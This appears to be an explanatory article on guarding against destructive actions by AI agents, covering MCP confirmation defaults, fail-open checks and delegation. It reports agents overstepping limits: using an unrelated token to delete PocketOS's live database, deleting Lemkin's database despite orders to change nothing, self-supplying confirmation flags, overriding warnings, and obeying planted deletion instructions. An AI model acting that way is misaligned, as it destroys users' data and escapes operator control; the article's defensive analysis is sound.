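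A bank customer has clearer protection. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can dispute the claim afterwards. This right generally doesn't apply if the customer approved the payment, even because of a forged invoice. Agents make it harder to tell whether a payment was authorised. A customer who told an agent to "pay my bills" may not have authorised every payment it then made. A signed mandate at least provides evidence of what the customer agreed to.

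In Utah, a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal and patients keep the right to sue, which the state says leaves an accountable practitioner behind each order. But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain conduct rules against a physician who only lends their name to the software's renewals and has no contact with the patient. That gives the physician less reason to fear for their licence. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability.

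Doctronic's terms of service had included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now says its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

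Payment mistakes also tend to be noticed sooner than prescription mistakes. A payee who hasn't received the money will usually complain within days, and the amount lost is known exactly. A patient on the wrong dose may notice nothing for months, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence of safety for renewals than for payments. A delay also helps more with payments. If the shop holds transfers to new payees for a day, the supplier has time to answer the phone, but holding a renewal for a day may leave a patient without medicine.

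Cost also limits how carefully a physician can check each renewal. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review costs $5, so the price makes sense only if most renewals eventually go out without individual review. Approval fatigue would make those two minutes even less useful. Software can do the parts of the check that need no judgment. It could hold back a blood thinner until a current kidney test is on file, just as a payment system can hold back a transfer to an unfamiliar account. The physician would then have the relevant facts available for the two-minute review.

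## How gates fail

In the best-known cases where an agent destroyed live data in 2025 and 2026, the agent made a mistake and no attacker was involved. The gate that should have stopped it was missing, covered only one route to the data, or allowed the call.

There is no reliable count of such cases. The security company Cyera, which sells protection against damage by agents, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 344 in which an agent damaged a business. It gives 188 as the number of cases where an agent caused direct harm without an outside attacker, but later gives the same figure for cases that involved live company systems. Its three categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Three entries each describe a bill of exactly $47,000, so some may be the same incident. The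 collection suggests that deletion is a common kind of reported harm (65 cases), but it can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the agents that caused no harm.

### No gate by default

Under MCP, either the host or the server can ask a person to confirm a write. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call, and the server can send the host a question to put to the user, which MCP calls elicitation. Under the standard, a person should be able to deny tool calls, but it doesn't specify which side must ask. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and hosts to find out how often neither asks for confirmation.

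The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 others at random. A program picked out tools that looked destructive, meaning a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run any command. Two language models then read the code of 366 of these tools and recorded what confirmation each tool required. The program had missed most of the destructive tools, so they also went through 40 repositories in full and adjusted their estimate.

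| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it doesn't label the tool destructive | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

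An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server, with a margin of error from 82% to 95%. The split between the first two rows is much less certain. Tools in the third row run once the call contains an argument like `confirm=true`. Because the model writes the call, it can add that argument without anyone's approval.

An approval step in the host would make up for this, but 32 of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have none by default. These are 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat, and all 16 toolkits for building agents, though 12 of the toolkits let a developer turn on approval or add a check before each call. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt before ordinary calls, Qwen Code lets a second model decide, and Codex prompts unless the tool's labels mark it as safe. In the 39 hosts other than Qwen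 Code and Codex, labeling a tool "destructive" makes no difference.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. This is close to the share of applications with no approval step (64%) because servers rarely request approval themselves. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share of pairs without approval to 47.5%. The calculation weights all applications equally, regardless of how many users they have, so it describes the software's default setup and is a poor measure of how many people are exposed.

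The researchers also ran seven hosts against a test server with a tool for deleting notes. When the server only labelled the tool, opencode and four toolkits deleted a note without asking for approval. Crush and Codex asked first, and Codex refused when it ran unattended.

In a further test, the list of notes contained a planted instruction to make a second deletion. Four of five cheap models carried it out in 479 of 960 runs through the four toolkits. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried. On the server that only labelled its tool, all 180 attempts succeeded. When the server required a confirmation flag, models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts, though the planted instruction hadn't mentioned it. Stronger models would probably attempt fewer of these deletions, but no approval step would stop the ones they did attempt.

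Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen in the 25 applications if one side changed its behaviour.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs where the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
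| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The change in the third row is the best of these. It follows the standard's rule that an unlabelled tool counts as destructive. Its drawback is that it adds needless prompts. In the last column, which covers harmless tools that looked destructive to the program, the share of pairs that produce a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many needless prompts stop reading them. An operator can avoid many of these prompts by labelling its own tools, so that the host prompts only for real writes. Developers who build on a toolkit should turn on its approval option, since the toolkit and the servers are otherwise unlikely to prompt for approval.

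Language models did most of the labelling in this study. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the recorded confirmation for 58 of them. They judged five of the actions labelled destructive to be reversible or harmless, so the models somewhat overcounted destructive tools. The figures also describe default settings, which a careful company may have changed.

### A credential broader than the task

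On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, published an account on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

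The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. The agent sent one call to Railway's API, which required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume holding the live data was gone.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

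Crane then asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of why it acted. But this one also quoted a rule the agent had been given, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his own project rules. The rule forbade destructive `git` commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a `git` command, so an agent could have done it without breaking the rule.

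Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's later post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on three points.

| | Crane, a day after the deletion | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | Off-site copies survived, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
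| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | All the data recovered |

Each side is partly right about tokens. Railway could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and a token for staging alone would have protected the live database. But Abdelwahab's list distinguishes tokens by where they work and includes no limits on what they can do, except for outside apps that sign in on a user's behalf. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its storage.

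Accounts of the recovery also conflict. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, and Halamish and Tokarev say some of it was permanently lost. But on 27 April Crane himself posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says it was restored "apparently in full". The reports of permanent loss probably reflect the first few days, when Crane had only the old backup.

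In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent could reach the live data with the same access it used for development, and Replit later said it would separate live data from development. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes the case among agent failures that involved no attacker.

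AWS had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro, in December 2025. Halamish and Tokarev, citing a press report, write that the agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment while fixing a fault. This took AWS's cost-analysis systems down for about 13 hours. Amazon, which has a product to defend, blamed misconfigured access rather than the agent. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a destructive repair and its access allowed it, but the access is the part an operator can fix.

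PocketOS's agent had to find its credential, whereas the agents at Replit and AWS already had the access they needed. In all three cases, the deletion would have failed with an error if the credential had been limited to the task. If a provider doesn't offer tokens that narrow, the operator can keep the broad one in a gateway that forwards only certain calls. Tokens also shouldn't be stored in files the agent can read. Backups belong under a different account, so that no credential the agent can reach can delete both the data and the copy.

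### A second route to the same system

At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website. That safeguard would have helped, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect at once.

The same difference had already affected another Railway customer, who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April and asked on the company's forum whether the data could be recovered (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour undo as the website and delayed the deletion of backups too.

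Railway's undo can restore a deleted volume, but not data deleted inside a volume that still exists. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased part of a database with that command and hoped for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios". The command leaves the volume in place, so there is no volume deletion to undo. An agent with a database password can do the same damage without calling Railway's API.

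Madden (2026) concedes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that no tool, including his own company's, can stop a program that holds the database password from connecting directly. The company, Prisma, makes software that changes the structure of databases. Its newest version refuses many dangerous changes, but it can detect changes made through a direct connection only after they happen. Prisma plans a service that will make the changes itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs rights to alter the live database. Madden is advertising that service, but its design is sound for the same reason as a gateway that alone holds the credential.

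Links between folders can also create a second route. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked a Claude Code agent in September 2026 to repair some software using only copies of the files. The test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the version history that Git could have used to restore them. The report relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is hard to check.

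A rule limiting the agent's deletions to the test folder could have allowed all of this, because the paths began there. The operating system should make the live files read-only for the agent's account, whatever path leads to them. The history needs a copy on another machine.

An operator should list every way to change each system that matters, such as the website, the API, command-line tools, a direct database connection and any automated pipeline. A check is most reliable in the system itself, where these routes meet. If the check can't go there, the agent shouldn't hold a credential for any route that lacks one.

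### An action in the wrong tier

A gate that covers every route still fails if the operator has put a dangerous action in the "run freely" tier. This can easily happen with commands whose names suggest they are read-only.

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website, let it run commands and asked it to repair the database's structure. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent destroyed the database within ten minutes. It had run `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the older version of Prisma wipes a scratch database without asking, then replays past changes in it. The agent had given the live database's address as the address of the scratch database.

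The command erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It also removed two of the tables themselves, because the outdated record of past changes didn't list them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Both accounts rely on the developer's own Reddit post.

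The command's real tier depends on one argument, the address of the scratch database, although its name suggests a read. The operator should therefore treat it as a write, or let the agent use it only through a small script that always supplies the scratch address. The agent's account on the live database also shouldn't have the right to drop tables.

The agent was mistaken about which database it was using, and a person approving the command might have missed that too. Checking the database itself is more reliable. In Prisma's new version, each database has a marker that records its current structure, and each planned change specifies the structure it starts from. If the two don't match, the software won't run the change. An operator could do something similar by storing the word "live" in every live database and having the gate read it before any structural change. If the gate can't read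 the marker, it should treat the database as live.

A tool's author can cause the same failure by mislabeling the tool. In Yao and colleagues' calculation, the 5.4% of pairs that would still run unapproved after hosts changed their defaults all involve destructive tools marked as read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools that the program missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Hosts would catch some of these mistakes if they skipped the prompt only for tools marked read-only, but users would see even more prompts.

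### A check that fails open

Some servers ask the user for confirmation but can act without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply, and only 38 refuse.

One database server in the registry requests confirmation before deleting an entire database, but deletes it anyway if the host doesn't support such requests. Four of the hosts in the study, including Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK, neither relay these requests nor show their own prompts by default. With any of these hosts, the user would see no prompt before the database was deleted.

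Some server authors deliberately leave out confirmation because they expect the host to ask for it. One server, which controls the mapping program QGIS, skips confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't gate these calls.

For a high-risk write, the server should refuse if it can't get an answer. Refusing everywhere would make many tools unusable today (see the 71% in the earlier table). Some of those refusals would be pointless, because the user might have approved a deletion in the host's own prompt, where the server can't see it. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains a person's approval. Servers could then refuse only when nobody had asked for approval. They would have to trust the declaration, much as hosts now have to trust tool labels,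 so this approach would suit a company that runs both the host and the server better than it would suit a public server.

A warning the agent can dismiss also fails open. Madden points out that database tools often print the option that overrides a warning in the warning itself. This is convenient for a developer, but an agent trying to finish its task may just rerun the command with that option. Madden describes a request about a single field that ended with 87 deleted tables, because the project's settings pointed at the live database and the tool didn't check. Overriding a warning like this should require something the agent doesn't have, such as a second person's login.

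The same failure occurs inside policy engines when a missing value makes a prohibition undefined, and in Kubernetes when Gatekeeper doesn't respond. The operator has to decide in advance, for each check, what happens if it can't finish. Ordinary reads can usually continue, but writes should stop unless stopping is dangerous, as it can be in an industrial plant.

### Authority that grows through delegation

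An agent that can't write may be able to ask another agent that can. Suppose the shop adds a support agent, which reads customers' messages and has no write tools but can pass jobs to the refund agent. A customer's message contains a planted instruction, and the support agent asks for a $50 refund on an old order. The gateway sees a call from the refund agent, for a valid order and within the limit, and allows it. The support agent is read-only on paper, but the writes it can cause are much wider:

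what an agent can cause = its own rights ∪ the rights of every agent that acts on its requests

This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the refund agent in place of the compiler. AWS's scheme for graduated autonomy deals with it by applying the lower of the two agents' tiers. Put in terms of rights:

rights for a delegated call = requester's rights ∩ recipient's rights

That is safe, but it defeats the purpose of connecting the two agents, because the support agent isn't allowed to issue refunds. The shop could instead treat whatever the support agent passes on as a proposal. A $30 refund that normally goes through automatically would then wait for a person's approval if the request began with an agent that reads strangers' messages.

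The gate can apply either rule only if it has a record of where the request started. The software that passes the job along should attach the identity of the user and of each agent involved, signed so that no model can alter it. If the support agent merely writes that a manager approved the refund, the gate should ignore it.

Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more authority than the user it represents. That is a sensible upper limit, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because Crane was entitled to delete the volume himself. A delegated credential should carry only the part of the user's authority that the job needs, and any helper the agent starts should receive less authority than the agent has.

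If a refund agent starts five helpers and each has its own daily limit of $500, together they can pay out $2,500 a day. The payment system should count all five helpers' payments against one limit. A delegating agent also shouldn't be able to choose who approves its request, because it could choose another agent.

### A configuration check

An operator can test for each of these failures on a copy of the system filled with invented data.

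| Failure | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Call a tool that deletes a dummy record, with the host's settings as staff actually use them | A prompt or a refusal appears before the record goes |
| Broad credential | Use the agent's credential for a write outside its task, and search the files it can read for other credentials | The service refuses the write, and the search finds nothing |
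| Second route | Try the same forbidden write through the website, the API, the command line and a direct connection | Every route refuses it |
| Wrong tier | Run each "run freely" tool with unusual but valid arguments, and compare the data before and after | Nothing has changed |
| Failing open | Stop the policy engine and submit one write that the policy forbids and one that it normally allows, then repeat with the approval channel disconnected | The gate refuses both writes each time, and somebody receives an alert |
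| Delegation | Have a read-only agent's account request a write from another agent | The gate refuses or asks a person, and the log names the original requester |
| Lost backups | Delete the test database with the agent's credential if it allows this, or with an administrator's if not, then restore it | The backup survives and staff can restore it in the time they have planned for |

When the policy engine is down, attempting a normally allowed write is a better test of whether the gate fails open than attempting a forbidden one. A narrow credential might block the forbidden write and hide the failure. The credential permits the allowed write, so only the gate can stop it.

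A script should submit the test calls, because a model may decline to make them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never attempted the planted deletion in Yao and colleagues' test, so an operator who relied on that model to make the call would have seen a perfect result even without a gate. Each test also needs a control, in which the same call goes through with the gate set to permit it. Otherwise, a call that failed because of a misspelled address could be mistaken for one the gate blocked.

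The operator should repeat the tests on the installed version after every update to the host, the tool servers or the policy. An update to Codex removed its strictest approval policy. Yao and colleagues found support for servers' questions in opencode's source code, but the released version lacked it in their live tests.
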